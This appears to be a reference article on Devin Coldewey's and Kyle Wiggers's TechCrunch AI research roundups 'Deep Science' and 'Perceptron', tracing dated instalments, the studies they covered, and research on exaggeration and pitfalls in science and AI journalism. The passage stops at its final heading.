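# Devin Coldewey's AI research roundup columns at TechCrunch: "Deep Science" and "Perceptron"

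## The columns, their authors and the flood of papers they answered

"Deep Science" and "Perceptron" were columns that ran between about 2020 and 2022 on TechCrunch, an American technology news site. In them, the reporter Devin Coldewey summarized new papers in machine learning, the building of software that learns patterns from data instead of following hand-written rules. His colleague Kyle Wiggers later shared some of the work. "Perceptron", the later name, refers to a simple artificial neuron that the psychologist Frank Rosenblatt introduced in the 1950s, an ancestor of today's neural networks.

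Michael Arrington and Keith Teare founded TechCrunch in 2005, and the site became known for startup news and for Disrupt, a yearly conference where young companies pitch to investors. Its owner, Verizon, sold it to the private equity firm Apollo in 2021, partway through the columns' run. A column about academic papers was a little unusual for the site, which mostly covered companies and products.

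The columns were research roundups, recurring articles that briefly summarize several new studies instead of reporting one at length. RobotShop's *Perceptron* notice, a short post on the robot retailer's community forum that links to one instalment, describes "Perceptron" as a "semiregular review of AI research", which suggests it had no fixed schedule. Import AI, a newsletter about AI research by Anthropic co-founder Jack Clark, has a similar form. The title of *Import AI 414* strings together three unrelated subjects, much as the "Perceptron" titles did. Clark also gave its first item a separate passage on how the researchers had built their study, which a roundup writer does not always have room to do.

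This account draws on a research lab's newsletters and web page, MIT's short records of its press coverage, the forum notice, trade news about Wiggers's jobs and Coldewey's own website, but not on the text of the columns. Some titles, dates and subjects can be checked against these sources, but the wording of the summaries and the number of studies in a typical instalment cannot.

### Coldewey and Wiggers

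Coldewey describes himself on his personal website as a writer and photographer in Seattle who covers "many topics in technology, science, and space" for TechCrunch. He has also written for MSNBC.com, NBC News and the camera site DPReview. The stories he lists on his site are all later than the columns, and their subjects range from an Apple advertisement to a new version of AlphaFold, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures. He mentions neither column on the page.

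Roush (2022) reported Wiggers's move to TechCrunch in *Wiggers departs VentureBeat for TechCrunch*, written for Talking Biz News, a site that follows the careers of business journalists. Wiggers had covered artificial intelligence as a senior staff writer at VentureBeat, another technology news site, and started at TechCrunch on 28 March 2022. Of the two, only Coldewey could have written the instalments before that date as a member of TechCrunch's staff.

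Wiggers continued to cover artificial intelligence at TechCrunch, which made him its AI editor in March 2025 (Roush, 2025, *Wiggers named AI editor at TechCrunch*). He left three months later for a job in communications (Roush, 2025, *AI editor Wiggers leaving TechCrunch*).

It is harder to establish how the two men divided the work, because neither man's name appears beside the title of either column in the outside records. The nearest evidence comes from media clips, the short records that a university keeps of news stories about its research. In one undated clip, MIT News credits Coldewey alone with a TechCrunch article covering two unrelated MIT studies, one on drug molecules and one on robots. The article looks like a roundup, though the clip gives no column name. In another clip, MIT News credits Wiggers and Coldewey jointly with a story about language and the brain, which confirms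 that they shared bylines on AI research. It is weaker evidence about "Perceptron", because the clip sits next to one about ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022, and the joint story may well be later than the column.

### What the dates establish

Three instalments of "Perceptron" have firm dates, all in the second half of 2022. The earliest appeared on 27 August and covered subjects including analog AI chips, particle accelerators and face-tracking "earables" (devices worn in the ear). The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *MIT IBM Watson AI Lab Summer 2022 Newsletter* (2022) links to it. The instalment in RobotShop's notice followed on 14 September, and its title refers to AI that "lights up the moon, improvises grammar and teaches robots to walk". The latest, "Perceptron: AI that sees with sound, learns to walk and predicts seismic physics", appeared on 7 November, and the lab's *MIT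 IBM Member Newsletter December 2022* (2022) links to it. The lab also lists that instalment by title and outlet on its web page *Multimodal Learning*, which collects work on systems combining sight, sound and text.

The gaps between these dates are 18 and 54 days. Other instalments may have appeared in between, so these gaps don't show how often the column ran.

There is no independent record of "Deep Science". It began in about 2020, but the date of its first instalment is not established. The date of the name change is not established either, so it is unclear whether Wiggers arrived before or after it. Nothing shows that the instalment of 7 November 2022 was the last. Coldewey's website lists a later story under the heading "This Week in AI", which looks like another recurring series, but he does not connect it with the older columns.

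### How fast the papers came

The columns' readers could not have followed machine learning research directly, and by 2022 most researchers could not either. *Predicting the Future of AI with AI* (Krenn, Buffoni and colleagues, 2022) measured the growth of research on arXiv, a public server where scientists post papers, often before peer review. The number of new papers per month was doubling roughly every 23 months across the four categories for artificial intelligence, neural computing and machine learning, which has one category in computer science and another in statistics.

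A doubling time converts into other rates with one formula. If a field produces N₀ papers a month now and the doubling time is T months, then after t months it produces

N(t) = N₀ × 2^(t/T).

With a doubling time of T = 23 months, monthly output grows by a factor of 2^(12/23), or about 1.44, in one year. Over three years, roughly the life of the columns, it grows by a factor of 2^(36/23), or just under three. Two monthly counts, N₁ and N₂, taken t months apart give a doubling time of t × ln 2 / ln(N₂/N₁). A field that went from 1,000 papers a month to 1,440 in a year would have a doubling time of 12 × 0.693 / 0.365, or about 23 months.

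Krenn and colleagues also count 143,000 papers in those categories from 1992 to 2020. They give no yearly counts, but the total and the doubling time yield a rough estimate of monthly output. Under steady exponential growth, the total published so far equals the current monthly output multiplied by T/ln 2, where T is the doubling time in months. That factor is about 33 here, which gives some 4,300 papers a month at the end of 2020, or about 140 a day. Reading each abstract for three minutes would have taken seven hours a day, weekends included. At the same growth rate, output would have reached close to 8,900 papers a month by the end of 2022, and the abstracts would have taken more than fourteen hours a day. Real growth was surely less even than the formula assumes, so these numbers indicate only the rough scale.

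With steady growth of this kind, as many papers appear in the latest doubling period as in all the time before it. At any point in the columns' run, about half of all the papers ever posted in these categories would therefore have been less than two years old.

A roundup can cover only a sample of that volume. The three dated instalments of "Perceptron" span 72 days, and the curve gives nearly 20,000 new papers for that period. Even if TechCrunch had published an instalment every week with ten studies in each, it would have covered about one paper in two hundred. The real share was probably much smaller, and some of the studies came from fields that post their work elsewhere. The choice of papers therefore mattered at least as much as the quality of the summaries. Readers saw only what had caught the writers' attention and had no practical way to find out what the column had missed.

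The doubling time measured in 2022 may no longer apply, because researchers have since begun to write papers with AI. If it did hold from late 2022 to late 2026, monthly output would now be a little more than four times what it was when the November instalment appeared, but only newer counts could confirm that.

Krenn and colleagues wanted to address the flood of papers with software that could point researchers to promising ideas. They first extracted about 64,000 concepts, such as "decision tree" or "neural network", from the titles and abstracts of the 143,000 papers. They linked two concepts whenever both occurred in the same title or abstract, and gave each link the paper's date. They then tested how well ten methods could predict which unlinked concepts would become linked within a few years. They scored each method by how often it ranked a pair that later became linked above a pair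 that did not, so guessing would score 50 percent. The best methods scored 93 percent, and more than 99.5 percent for pairs that went on to appear together in at least three papers.

Much of AI research was quite predictable from the pattern of earlier work. The network had also become more centralized, with a small set of concepts accounting for a growing share of the links, and "neural network" had been the best-connected concept since 2015. A tool that makes such predictions can help a specialist find a new topic, but not a reader who wants to know what a neural network has just done for seismology, or whether to believe it. The surviving "Perceptron" titles lean towards the second kind of reader. They mention the moon, earthquakes, walking robots and particle accelerators, and hardly any methods.

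### From paper to column

Machine learning researchers usually first publish a result as a preprint, a paper released before peer review, in which other specialists check it for a journal or conference. Conferences matter as much as journals in this field, and a preprint may circulate for months before either accepts it. If the result looks newsworthy, the researchers' university may then issue a press release. Reporters work from the release, the paper, interviews or some mixture of these. The university's press office may later log the resulting story as a media clip, and several traces of TechCrunch's work survive because of such logs.

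A university's press office is the first to frame a study for a general audience, choosing what to stress, such as its promise, risk, usefulness or novelty. The office has an interest in making the university's work look important. A roundup writer, with about a paragraph per study, has less room than most reporters to change that framing.

One item in the November 2022 instalment can be traced along most of this path. Researchers at MIT, Carnegie Mellon University and the MIT-IBM lab were due to present a paper on modelling how sound travels through a room at NeurIPS, one of the main machine learning conferences. MIT News announced the work on 1 November in a release, *Using sound to model the world*, which quotes one of the authors calling the work "an exciting research direction". The "Perceptron" instalment appeared six days later, and in December the MIT-IBM lab linked to both in its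 newsletter.

The order is consistent with the columnist working from the release, but doesn't prove that he did. Coldewey or Wiggers could have found the paper independently, or a press officer could have written to them. Coldewey invites pitches on his website and gives his TechCrunch address for them. The headlines differ slightly. MIT's was about using sound to "model the world", while TechCrunch's described an AI that "sees with sound". TechCrunch's is more vivid, and it makes a method for predicting what a listener would hear seem closer to vision. Popular Science also covered the study, with a similar headline about revealing "the structure of unseen spaces".

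Most of this record exists because MIT and its partners kept track of coverage of their own research in the lab's newsletters, on its project page and in the media clips. The instalment about walking robots was also obviously relevant to RobotShop's forum. MIT's work is therefore prominent in what survives, but this doesn't show that Coldewey and Wiggers favoured MIT. A laboratory that kept no such list could have appeared in the columns just as often without any record surviving.

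## Research the columns covered, and what followed them

The titles of the three dated "Perceptron" instalments name nine subjects. Two have been matched to studies by the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab, which confirmed the connection in its newsletters. Three others have likely matches, inferred from subject and date. The studies behind the remaining four are unknown.

| Instalment | Subject in the title | Study | Match |
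|---|---|---|---|
| 27 August 2022 | Analog AI chips | Proton-based resistors, MIT | Confirmed |
| 27 August 2022 | Face-tracking earables | EarIO, Cornell | Inferred |
| 27 August 2022 | Particle accelerators | Unknown | None |
| 14 September 2022 | Lighting up the moon | Images of shadowed craters, ETH Zurich and others | Inferred |
| 14 September 2022 | Improvising grammar | Learning the rules of word forms, MIT, Cornell and McGill | Inferred |
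| 14 September 2022 | Robots that walk like humans | Unknown | None |
| 7 November 2022 | Seeing with sound | Model of room acoustics, MIT and Carnegie Mellon | Confirmed |
| 7 November 2022 | Learning to walk | Unknown | None |
| 7 November 2022 | Seismic physics | Unknown | None |

The columns' titles probably left out some studies, since RobotShop's notice suggests that the September instalment covered more items than its title mentioned. No independent record connects a named study with "Deep Science".

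### The two confirmed studies

The August study concerned hardware. In a digital chip, a neural network's weights (the numbers that set how strongly one artificial neuron influences another) sit in memory, and the processor has to fetch them for each calculation. An analog chip stores each weight as the conductance of a small component and does the arithmetic in the same place. If Vᵢ is the voltage on input wire i, and Gᵢⱼ is the conductance of the component that joins it to output wire j, the current on the output wire is

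Iⱼ = Σᵢ Gᵢⱼ Vᵢ.

Neural networks spend most of their time computing weighted sums like this one, and a grid of components computes many at once. Engineers can change the resistance of a programmable resistor. Adam Zewe of MIT News describes these resistors as the counterpart of the transistors in a digital chip.

Training a network means adjusting those resistances repeatedly. The MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's *Annual Report 2021–2022* (2022) explains how the MIT device does this. A voltage pulse pushes protons out of a palladium reservoir, through a glass with nanometre-sized pores and into a channel made of an oxide such as tungsten trioxide. The protons reversibly change how well the channel conducts.

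MIT announced the result on 28 July 2022, a month before the instalment. In its summer newsletter, the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab said the device was a million times faster than the team's earlier versions and about a million times faster than synapses in the human brain. The same newsletter summarizes a New Scientist story that gives a factor of only 10,000 for biological synapses. The two figures may differ because they assume different synapse speeds. The comparison with the team's earlier versions is easier to interpret, though it applies to single components and not a working computer.

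Large arrays and on-chip training were still goals when the lab wrote its annual report. That December, Genkina (2022) reported in IEEE Spectrum on several advances in electrochemical RAM, a family of battery-inspired devices that work on similar principles. The newer versions used less energy, held their memory longer and took up less space. Even so, the large AI models of 2026 run on digital chips.

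The November study dealt with sound in rooms. A room adds echoes to every sound, and acousticians describe them with an impulse response, which is what a listener would hear if the source made one very short click. If h is the impulse response for a given source position and listener position, and s is any other sound from that source, the listener hears

y(t) = ∫ h(τ) s(t − τ) dτ.

Each instant of the original sound produces its own series of echoes, and the listener hears the sum of them all. Measuring h everywhere is impractical, because a room with 1,000 possible positions has a million pairs of source and listener. The researchers instead trained a neural network on a limited number of recordings, and it learned to predict the response at unmeasured positions.

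In a media clip on TechCrunch's report, MIT News adds that the system can learn a room's geometry from the recordings, which helps build a picture of the room. This gives the phrase "sees with sound" in the column's title some basis.

The clip credits Wiggers and Coldewey jointly, and the MIT-IBM Watson AI Lab's December newsletter links TechCrunch's coverage of the same study to the 7 November instalment. Unless TechCrunch covered the study twice, the two men wrote that instalment together.

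The match for the August "earables" item is weaker. *EarIO* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) describes an earphone that tracks facial expressions with a speaker and a microphone on each side of the head. The face reflects the sound differently as it moves, and a neural network reconstructs the expression from the echoes. The paper appeared in July 2022, so the subject and date both fit, but the media coverage Li lists for it is all from Cornell's own outlets, not TechCrunch.

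### The instalment of 14 September 2022

The moon and grammar items in the September instalment probably refer to studies that universities announced on 29 and 30 August, about two weeks earlier. Both matches are inferences, but the moon match is stronger because ETH Zurich's headline, "AI illuminates permanently shadowed regions on the moon", is very close to the column's "lights up the moon".

At the lunar poles the Sun stays near the horizon, and direct sunlight never reaches the floors of some craters. These places are at roughly −170 to −240 °C, so ice could survive there and supply astronauts with water or rocket propellant (Schmid, 2022, *AI illuminates permanently shadowed regions on the moon*). NASA's Lunar Reconnaissance Orbiter can photograph the crater floors using the little light that bounces off nearby slopes, but a long exposure blurs the picture because the spacecraft is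 moving, and a short one collects so little light that noise hides the ground.

The researchers' software, HORUS, removes the noise with two neural networks. The first, DeStripeNet, deals with noise from the camera itself. The team had more than 70,000 calibration images from the Moon's dark side for this, according to the University of Oxford's *Peering into the Moon's permanently shadowed regions with AI*. Those images contained almost no light, so nearly everything the camera recorded was noise. HORUS also uses the camera's temperature and the orbiter's path to identify which patterns are artifacts.

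The second network, PhotonNet, learned from pairs of images of sunlit ground. According to DeepLearning.AI's article *The Dark Side of the Moon — Lit Up!*, the researchers darkened both images and added simulated noise to one. PhotonNet learned to predict the noise, which HORUS then subtracts from the first network's output.

The team's first paper on HORUS, in 2021, covered 17 shadowed regions at one to two metres per pixel, five to ten times finer than any earlier images. The study that "Perceptron" probably covered, *Cryogeomorphic characterization of shadowed regions in the Artemis exploration zone* (Bickel and colleagues, 2022), applied the method to the area where NASA plans to land Artemis astronauts. Bickel and colleagues wanted to reduce the risk for missions that enter the shadows, where the small-scale surface was largely unknown. They examined 44 regions more than 40 metres across,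 as ScienceAlert reported, and could make out features about a metre in size.

They saw no ice. Other instruments had already detected water at the poles, so Bickel concluded that any ice must be underground or mixed into the soil. The images were probably more useful for planning routes than for finding water.

Two missions that were supposed to use them missed their 2023 dates. Schmid mentions one of them, an Intuitive Machines lander due that spring with a small hopping robot. It flew in early 2025 and tipped over on landing, and the hopper never left it. The other was NASA's VIPER rover, whose planned area contained three of the craters from the first paper. Work on the images has continued elsewhere. *A Retinex-based zero-shot learning method for permanently shadowed regions' image enhancement*, from researchers at Wuhan University, takes another approach, treating an image as the product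 of the light falling on a surface and the share that the surface reflects. "Zero-shot" means that the method needs no example images to learn from.

*Synthesizing theories of human language with Bayesian program induction* (Ellis, Albright and colleagues, 2022) is probably the grammar study. It describes a program that works out how a language builds words and how sounds change when the parts meet. In English, for example, the plural ending sounds like "z" in "dogs", "s" in "cats" and "iz" in "horses", but linguists assume a single ending, /z/, and two rules. The /z/ becomes /s/ after unvoiced consonants such as /t/, and it gains a vowel after hissing sounds such as /s/. The program had to find the stems, endings and rules from a list of words and their meanings.

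The data came from 70 textbook exercises in 58 languages. Each exercise had at most a few hundred words and isolated a handful of patterns, which made the task far easier than learning a whole language.

Ellis and colleagues call the set of rules T and the lexicon, which holds the stems, prefixes and suffixes, L. Each word in the data has a form f and a meaning m. The program looks for the T and L that maximize

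P(T, L | UG) × ∏ 1[f = Phonology(Morphology(m))].

Morphology joins the prefix, stem and suffix, and Phonology applies the rules to the result in order. The bracket equals 1 if this gives the right pronunciation and 0 otherwise, so one wrong word eliminates a grammar. The first term then favours a compact lexicon with few, simple rules. UG stands for "universal grammar" and contains what the researchers built in about languages in general, including the form rules can take.

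One of their examples is the Serbo-Croatian word for "clear", which is "yasan" in the masculine and "yasna" in the feminine. The feminine normally adds "a", so a stem of "yasan" would wrongly give "yasana". The solution is to store the stem as "yasn" and add a rule that inserts "a" between two consonants at the end of a word. This rule makes the masculine "yasan", and the feminine needs no change.

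There are too many possible grammars to test one by one. A SAT solver, which checks whether a set of logical conditions can all be true at once, can search them exhaustively for small problems but not for large ones. Ellis and colleagues therefore started with a small grammar, found data it could not explain, and had the solver try every small change that might account for that data. They then repeated these steps with the revised grammar. This method is much faster than searching for the whole grammar at once, but it can miss the best grammar.

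The program recovered the complete lexicon in 60 percent of the exercises and most of it in 79 percent. The researchers also graded its rules by hand in 15 random exercises, and the rules were nearly always right when the lexicon was. The linguist who helped grade them was one of the paper's authors. A typical solution took 3.6 hours. SyPhon, a rival program designed to answer in seconds or minutes, failed on 76 percent of the exercises.

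In another experiment, the program looked for patterns that many languages share. It derived 21 rule templates from 30 of the exercises. One template was for vowel harmony, in which the vowels of a word must match. With these templates, the program solved, on average, 31 percent more of each of the hardest exercises.

Much of this success depended on what the researchers had built in. When they removed the features that group similar sounds and the ability to write long-range rules, the program could solve only the simplest exercises. It also couldn't handle languages such as Tagalog that form words by repeating syllables. It discovered rules within a theory linguists had already worked out, which is still impressive but narrower than discovering grammar from nothing.

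"Improvises" is an odd word for this. It fits best with another experiment in the paper, in which the program learned patterns in made-up words from a few examples, as infants do in classic studies. The lab's summer newsletter lists a report on the study by the technology site Dataconomy but none by TechCrunch. This is weak evidence against the match, since the newsletter may have gone out before 14 September.

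In *Human-like Few-Shot Learning via Bayesian Reasoning over Natural Language* (2023), Ellis kept the Bayesian approach but had a language model propose hypotheses in ordinary English. *Induction and Inquiry via Probabilistic Reasoning over Language and Code* (2026) cites both papers, so researchers were still drawing on this line of work four years after the column.

The walking robots remain unidentified. The UC San Diego Contextual Robotics Institute's *Press Clips* (2022) has no entry between 12 and 29 September. The 12 September entry is a Cosmos story about research on ants and many-legged robots, whose walking resembles slithering. That hardly fits a title about walking like humans. The institute's *Press Clips* (2021) has nothing from TechCrunch in the last three months of that year.

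### Research that TechCrunch reported separately

Other TechCrunch reporters also covered machine learning research, almost certainly in separate articles. Darrell Etherington wrote about a "liquid" learning system that, according to MIT News, can keep adapting after training. Some of its inventors later founded Liquid AI. Brian Heater covered robots that assemble themselves from small building blocks, according to MIT News' *In the Media*.

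According to an MIT News clip, Etherington also reported on an MIT chip with thousands of artificial synapses, which could let small devices run AI without a data centre. The August "Perceptron" included a very similar artificial-synapse chip, but TechCrunch apparently gave the chip Etherington covered a full story, so the topic alone did not decide which studies went into the column. Timing, the reporter's interest or the ease of explaining a practical use may have mattered more.

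Clips that name only Wiggers or Coldewey are harder to classify because MIT does not note whether the text came from a separate story or a column. According to an MIT News clip that must date from after he joined TechCrunch in March 2022, Wiggers described an algorithm that labels images pixel by pixel. Other MIT News clips show that Coldewey wrote about a model that checks a person's cough for signs of Covid-19 and a robotic platform that runs an experiment and uses the result to adjust the set-up for the next trial.

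### After 2022

By spring 2024 Coldewey was contributing to "This Week in AI". Coldewey's website lists an instalment about generative AI and how to compensate creators, which is an industry dispute rather than a new paper. The title suggests the newer series opened with news or commentary, though it may well have included research further down.

Wiggers and Coldewey were still reporting on individual studies together. MIT News credits them with a story on a model that predicts the phase of a physical system, such as whether a material is magnetic. That research probably dates from May 2024. The instalment on Coldewey's site seems to be slightly older, because it is listed below a story on that month's AlphaFold update and the list appears to run from newest to oldest. The phase study could have been in a later instalment, but MIT News does not name the series.

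Physicists usually tell phases apart with an order parameter, a quantity that changes at the transition. For water and ice, according to MIT News, it could be the proportion of molecules that belong to the crystal lattice. Choosing a good order parameter takes expertise, and for an unfamiliar material, physicists may not know what to measure. Earlier machine learning methods trained a classifier to sort measurements into phases directly.

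The newer method starts from a generative model, which gives the probability of each possible measurement x under each label y. Bayes' rule turns this into a classifier:

P(y | x) = P(x | y) P(y) / Σ P(x | y′) P(y′),

where the sum runs over all the labels y′. Suppose that a certain arrangement of atoms has a probability of 0.03 under the "magnetic" label and 0.01 under "non-magnetic", and that both labels are equally likely at the start. The chance that the sample is magnetic is then 0.03 / (0.03 + 0.01), or 75 percent. For many systems physicists can already calculate or simulate these probabilities, so they don't have to train a separate classifier. Applied across a range of temperatures or pressures, the method shows where the measurements change most sharply, and a phase transition probably lies there.

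### Gaps in the record

The five studies with a confirmed or likely match come from chip design, wearable sensors, planetary science, linguistics and acoustics. None of the nine subjects named in the titles is a chatbot or an image generator, although the image generator Stable Diffusion was released publicly five days before the August instalment. TechCrunch probably covered such products as ordinary news. The titles mostly name uses of machine learning in other fields, but they may highlight the strangest items in an instalment and leave out the more typical ones.

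The list says much less about institutions, since most of the records behind it come from MIT and its partners. A short calculation shows how far this could distort the picture. Suppose that a share p of a column's items came from MIT, and that a record survives for a fraction a of those items and a fraction b of all others. MIT's share of the surviving records would then be

pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

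If MIT supplied only 10 percent of the items, but half of its items left a record against 2 percent of the rest, MIT would account for about 74 percent of the recorded items. Nobody knows the actual rates for these columns, so the list can't be used to rank universities or estimate any university's share of the items.

Even the institutions' own records of press coverage are selective. In its annual report, the MIT-IBM lab names TechCrunch among the outlets that covered its work, but the eight stories it displays are all from other outlets. For the proton-based chip, it chose New Scientist's article over the "Perceptron" item.

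Universities also emphasize their own role in shared work. MIT's clip attributes the phase study to researchers "at MIT and elsewhere", but Morsch (2024), in *Mapping phase diagrams with generative classifiers*, says a University of Basel team led it under the physicist Christoph Bruder, with colleagues at MIT. Sorting the columns' studies by institution from MIT's clips alone would wrongly credit this one to MIT.

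## How well short summaries carry research, and how AI news was judged

Mistakes in science news can begin in a university's own press release. Sumner, Vivian-Griffiths and colleagues (2014), in *The association between exaggeration in health related science news and academic press releases*, measured how closely the news follows such releases. They checked 462 press releases on health research, issued by 20 leading British universities in 2011, and 668 related news stories for claims that went beyond the original papers. For instance, if a paper had found only a correlation between stress and drinking wine, a story saying that wine causes stress counted as exaggerated.

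Exaggeration was common in the press releases. Of those to which each measure applied, 40 percent gave stronger advice than the paper, 33 percent made stronger causal claims and 36 percent went further in applying non-human research to people. When a release overstated a causal claim, 81 percent of the news stories did too, compared with 18 percent when it did not. The odds of a story overstating the claim were therefore roughly 20 times higher when the release had done so. This odds ratio was 6.5 for advice and 56 for non-human research.

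These are correlations, and a scientist who oversells a result to the press office may do the same in interviews. It also isn't clear that exaggeration leads to more coverage. News outlets covered 57 percent of the releases with overstated causal claims and 50 percent of the others, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

Bratton, Adams and colleagues (2019), in *The association between exaggeration in health-related science news and academic press releases*, repeated the study with 348 releases from 2014 and 2015. The link held for causal claims and non-human research, with odds ratios of about 24 and 27, but not for advice. The definition of exaggeration may partly explain this, since a release that warned readers not to eat too much chocolate counted as exaggerated if the paper had no such warning. Exaggerated releases again did not get significantly more coverage, although a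 Dutch study that Bratton and colleagues cite found them 1.5 times as likely to reach the news.

Both studies deal with health, not machine learning. To judge a story's causal claims, the researchers looked only at its opening, because journalists put their main claims there. This matters for roundups because an item often has room for little more than its main claims.

### Studies of AI news

Research on AI news has mostly dealt with full articles in large outlets. In *An Industry-Led Debate*, Brennen and Nielsen examined eight months of coverage in six British outlets. Nearly 60 percent of the articles were about new industry products, announcements and initiatives, and 12 percent mentioned Elon Musk, according to the Oxford Internet Institute's *UK media coverage of artificial intelligence dominated by industry and industry sources* (2018). Journalists rarely asked whether AI was the best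 solution to a problem. *Making Robots Public* (2019), from Wolfson College, Cambridge, lists the outlets as the Telegraph, the Mail, the Guardian, HuffPost, the BBC and the British edition of Wired, so TechCrunch was not in the sample.

The institute's press release also says that a third of the articles relied on industry sources. The Reuters Institute's *How news coverage, often uncritical, helps build up the AI hype* instead says that 33 percent of the individual sources were from industry. This fits the factsheet's own summary better, so the press release seems to have misreported one of its main numbers.

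Nguyen and Hekman (2022), in *The news framing of artificial intelligence*, analysed 3,098 articles published between January 2010 and May 2021 in the New York Times, the Guardian, Wired and Gizmodo. Software sorted the articles into 14 groups by vocabulary, and another program searched them for words linked to four risks: data bias, surveillance, cybercrime and disinformation. More than half of the articles mentioned at least one of these risks, and coverage became more critical over time. Wired and Gizmodo were slightly more positive than the two newspapers. TechCrunch, also a technology site, was not in the sample and may differ.

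Nguyen and Hekman conclude that stories about research and technical advances mention risks less often than stories about AI in use, but their figures only partly support this. Data bias came up in 31 percent of the 564 research articles, about the same as in the whole sample, and surveillance came up in 16 percent, compared with 24 percent overall. The gap is much wider for the 179 articles on technology development, where 11 percent mentioned bias and 12 percent mentioned surveillance. A word count also can't show whether an article took the risk seriously or mentioned it in passing.

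Two later studies cover the columns' own years more closely, though neither included TechCrunch. The University of Manchester's *Less hype, more drama* describes a study of the New York Times, the Dutch De Volkskrant and the Brazilian Folha de S.Paulo from June 2020 to September 2023, which found their coverage more nuanced and critical than earlier accounts had assumed. In *Disappointment or hype*, Vicsek et al. (2026) analysed 208 articles published in three American newspapers in the year before generative AI took off. They treat the news media as both monitoring hype and possibly contributing to it.

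### Eighteen pitfalls

TechCrunch was one of the outlets sampled for a well-known list of faults in AI reporting, *A checklist of eighteen pitfalls in AI journalism* (Kapoor and Narayanan, 2022). Kapoor and Narayanan published the list on 30 September 2022, between the September and November instalments of "Perceptron". They say in the accompanying essay, *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism*, that they analysed more than 50 stories from the New York Times, CNN, the Financial Times, TechCrunch and VentureBeat, where Wiggers had worked until that spring. None of the examples in the checklist comes from TechCrunch, and they give no count of faults by outlet, so their work can't be used to grade the site, let alone the columns.

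The table lists all 18. The last column is a rough estimate of how many extra words a writer would need to avoid each fault, and it does not come from the checklist.

| Pitfall | What goes wrong | Extra words |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Attributing agency to AI | Software seems to act without human supervision | None |
| 2. Suggestive imagery | A humanoid robot illustrates a story about software | None |
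| 3. Comparison with human intelligence | The system seems to learn as people do | Few |
| 4. Comparison with human skills | A narrow test looks like a fair contest with people | Some |
| 5. Hyperbole | "Groundbreaking", with no evidence | None |
| 6. Comparison with historical transformations | AI appears as the new electricity | None |
| 7. Unjustified claims about the future | Speculation appears as a forecast | None |
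| 8. False claims about progress | The tool cannot do what the story says | Few |
| 9. Incorrect claims about a study | The study did not find what the story says | Few |
| 10. Deep-sounding terms | "Magic" stands for routine computation | None |
| 11. Treating developers as neutral | Only the people behind a tool comment on it | Many |
| 12. Reusing publicity terms | Marketing language replaces an explanation | Few |
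| 13. No limitations | Bias, weak testing or misuse never comes up | Some |
| 14. Limitations played down | They come last or get little room | Some |
| 15. "Skeptics" framing | Critics seem merely to lack vision | Few |
| 16. Downplaying human labour | The people who build and run the system disappear | Some |
| 17. Numbers without caveats | "90 percent accurate", with no explanation | Some |
| 18. Fallacy of inscrutability | A "black box" excuses its developers | None |

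A writer can avoid many of these faults in a short item by changing a verb or cutting an adjective. Faults that take more space to fix are harder to avoid, especially the lack of an outside opinion. Princeton CITP's *CITP researcher Sayash Kapoor has advice for journalists covering AI* quotes the AI researcher Abeba Birhane as saying that reporters who repeat what a model's producer tells them "end up becoming a PR machine themselves". But a roundup writer would not have time to call an independent expert about every study.

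Numbers can also mislead when they aren't explained. Kapoor and Narayanan cite a Bloomberg story that said an algorithm predicted crime with "90% accuracy" but didn't explain the figure. If crimes occurred in only one of every ten cases tested, a program that always answered "no crime" would also be right 90 percent of the time. A sentence about this comparison would help, but it would take up a quarter of a four-sentence item.

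Correcting a claim about a study may need only a few words, but it takes a lot of time because the writer has to read the paper. A writer covering ten papers has less time for each than a writer covering one.

Longer articles can still be inaccurate. *Eighteen pitfalls to beware of in AI journalism* finds 19 problems in a 1,500-word New York Times feature about Bakpax, a tool for grading schoolwork. The feature relied almost entirely on company spokespeople. Bakpax closed in May 2022.

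There is still a reasonable case for brief, wide coverage. If most AI news starts with a product, a column that starts with papers shows readers work they would otherwise miss, including results too modest for a full story. The press release studies also suggest that a writer can state such results plainly without losing much interest, at least from news editors. But a careful trial and a quick demonstration can look equally solid when each gets two sentences, and a link to the paper helps only the readers who follow it.

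### The chatbot and the conspiracy theories

One later story by Wiggers and Coldewey can be compared directly with its source. According to an undated MIT News clip, the two reporters covered a "new generative AI model developed by MIT researchers" for arguing against conspiracy theories. The clip doesn't mention a column, and the study came out in September 2024, so the story falls outside the dated run of "Perceptron". The clip also includes two quoted passages from the reporters, so their words can be separated from MIT's.

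*Durably reducing conspiracy beliefs through dialogues with AI* (Costello, Pennycook and Rand, 2024) used GPT-4 Turbo, an existing OpenAI model, with instructions to persuade people out of a belief. MIT Sloan's own release, *Can AI talk us out of conspiracy theories?* (2024), mistakenly mentions ChatGPT in its opening lines, while the reporters' passage correctly says "a chatbot". Pennycook worked at Cornell, not MIT.

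Each participant first described a conspiracy theory they believed and their evidence for it. The model condensed this into a short statement, and the participant rated it from 0 (definitely false) to 100 (definitely true). The researchers excluded anyone who rated it below 50. In the first of two main experiments, 60 percent of the participants then discussed the theory with the chatbot, which was given their reasons and argued against them. The other 40 percent, the control group, talked with it about a neutral topic. Everyone then rated the statement again.

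The reporters wrote that the chatbot "gently, patiently, and endlessly offered counterevidence". "Endlessly" is an exaggeration, at least for the experiment, where the conversations had three rounds and lasted 8.4 minutes on average.

They also reported a "20% reduction in the associated belief two months later". This is easy to misread as one person in five giving up a conspiracy theory. The figure is a relative drop in the average rating:

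reduction = (rating before − rating after) / rating before.

Someone whose belief fell from 80 to 64 would show a 20 percent reduction but still lean towards the theory. In the first experiment, belief fell by 21.4 percent in the treatment group and 1.0 percent in the control group, a difference of 16.8 points on the scale. In the second, it fell by 19.4 and 2.9 percent, a difference of 12.3 points. Separately, 27.4 percent of the treatment group in the first experiment crossed to the doubtful side of the scale, compared with 2.4 percent of the control group.

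The two-month figure is right, but belief fell immediately after the conversation. The researchers contacted participants in the first experiment again after ten days and two months and found no significant change. About 14 percent did not complete the follow-up. Even if all of them had returned to their original belief, the effect would still have been 12.7 points.

Even a summary by the scientists themselves can blur details. The paper's abstract says the researchers engaged 2,190 participants in "personalized evidence-based dialogues", but that total includes the control group, so fewer people than that had a chatbot argue against their theory.

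A short item could still have included the main facts:

*About 2,000 believers in conspiracy theories rated their belief before and after a short chat with OpenAI's GPT-4 Turbo. If the chatbot argued against the theory, belief fell by a fifth and stayed down for two months. If it discussed something else, belief barely changed.*

That is 45 words, compared with 39 in the two passages MIT quotes. The rest of the TechCrunch story may well have included the missing details, so this tests what fits in the space, not the quality of the reporters' work.

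### What happened to the finding

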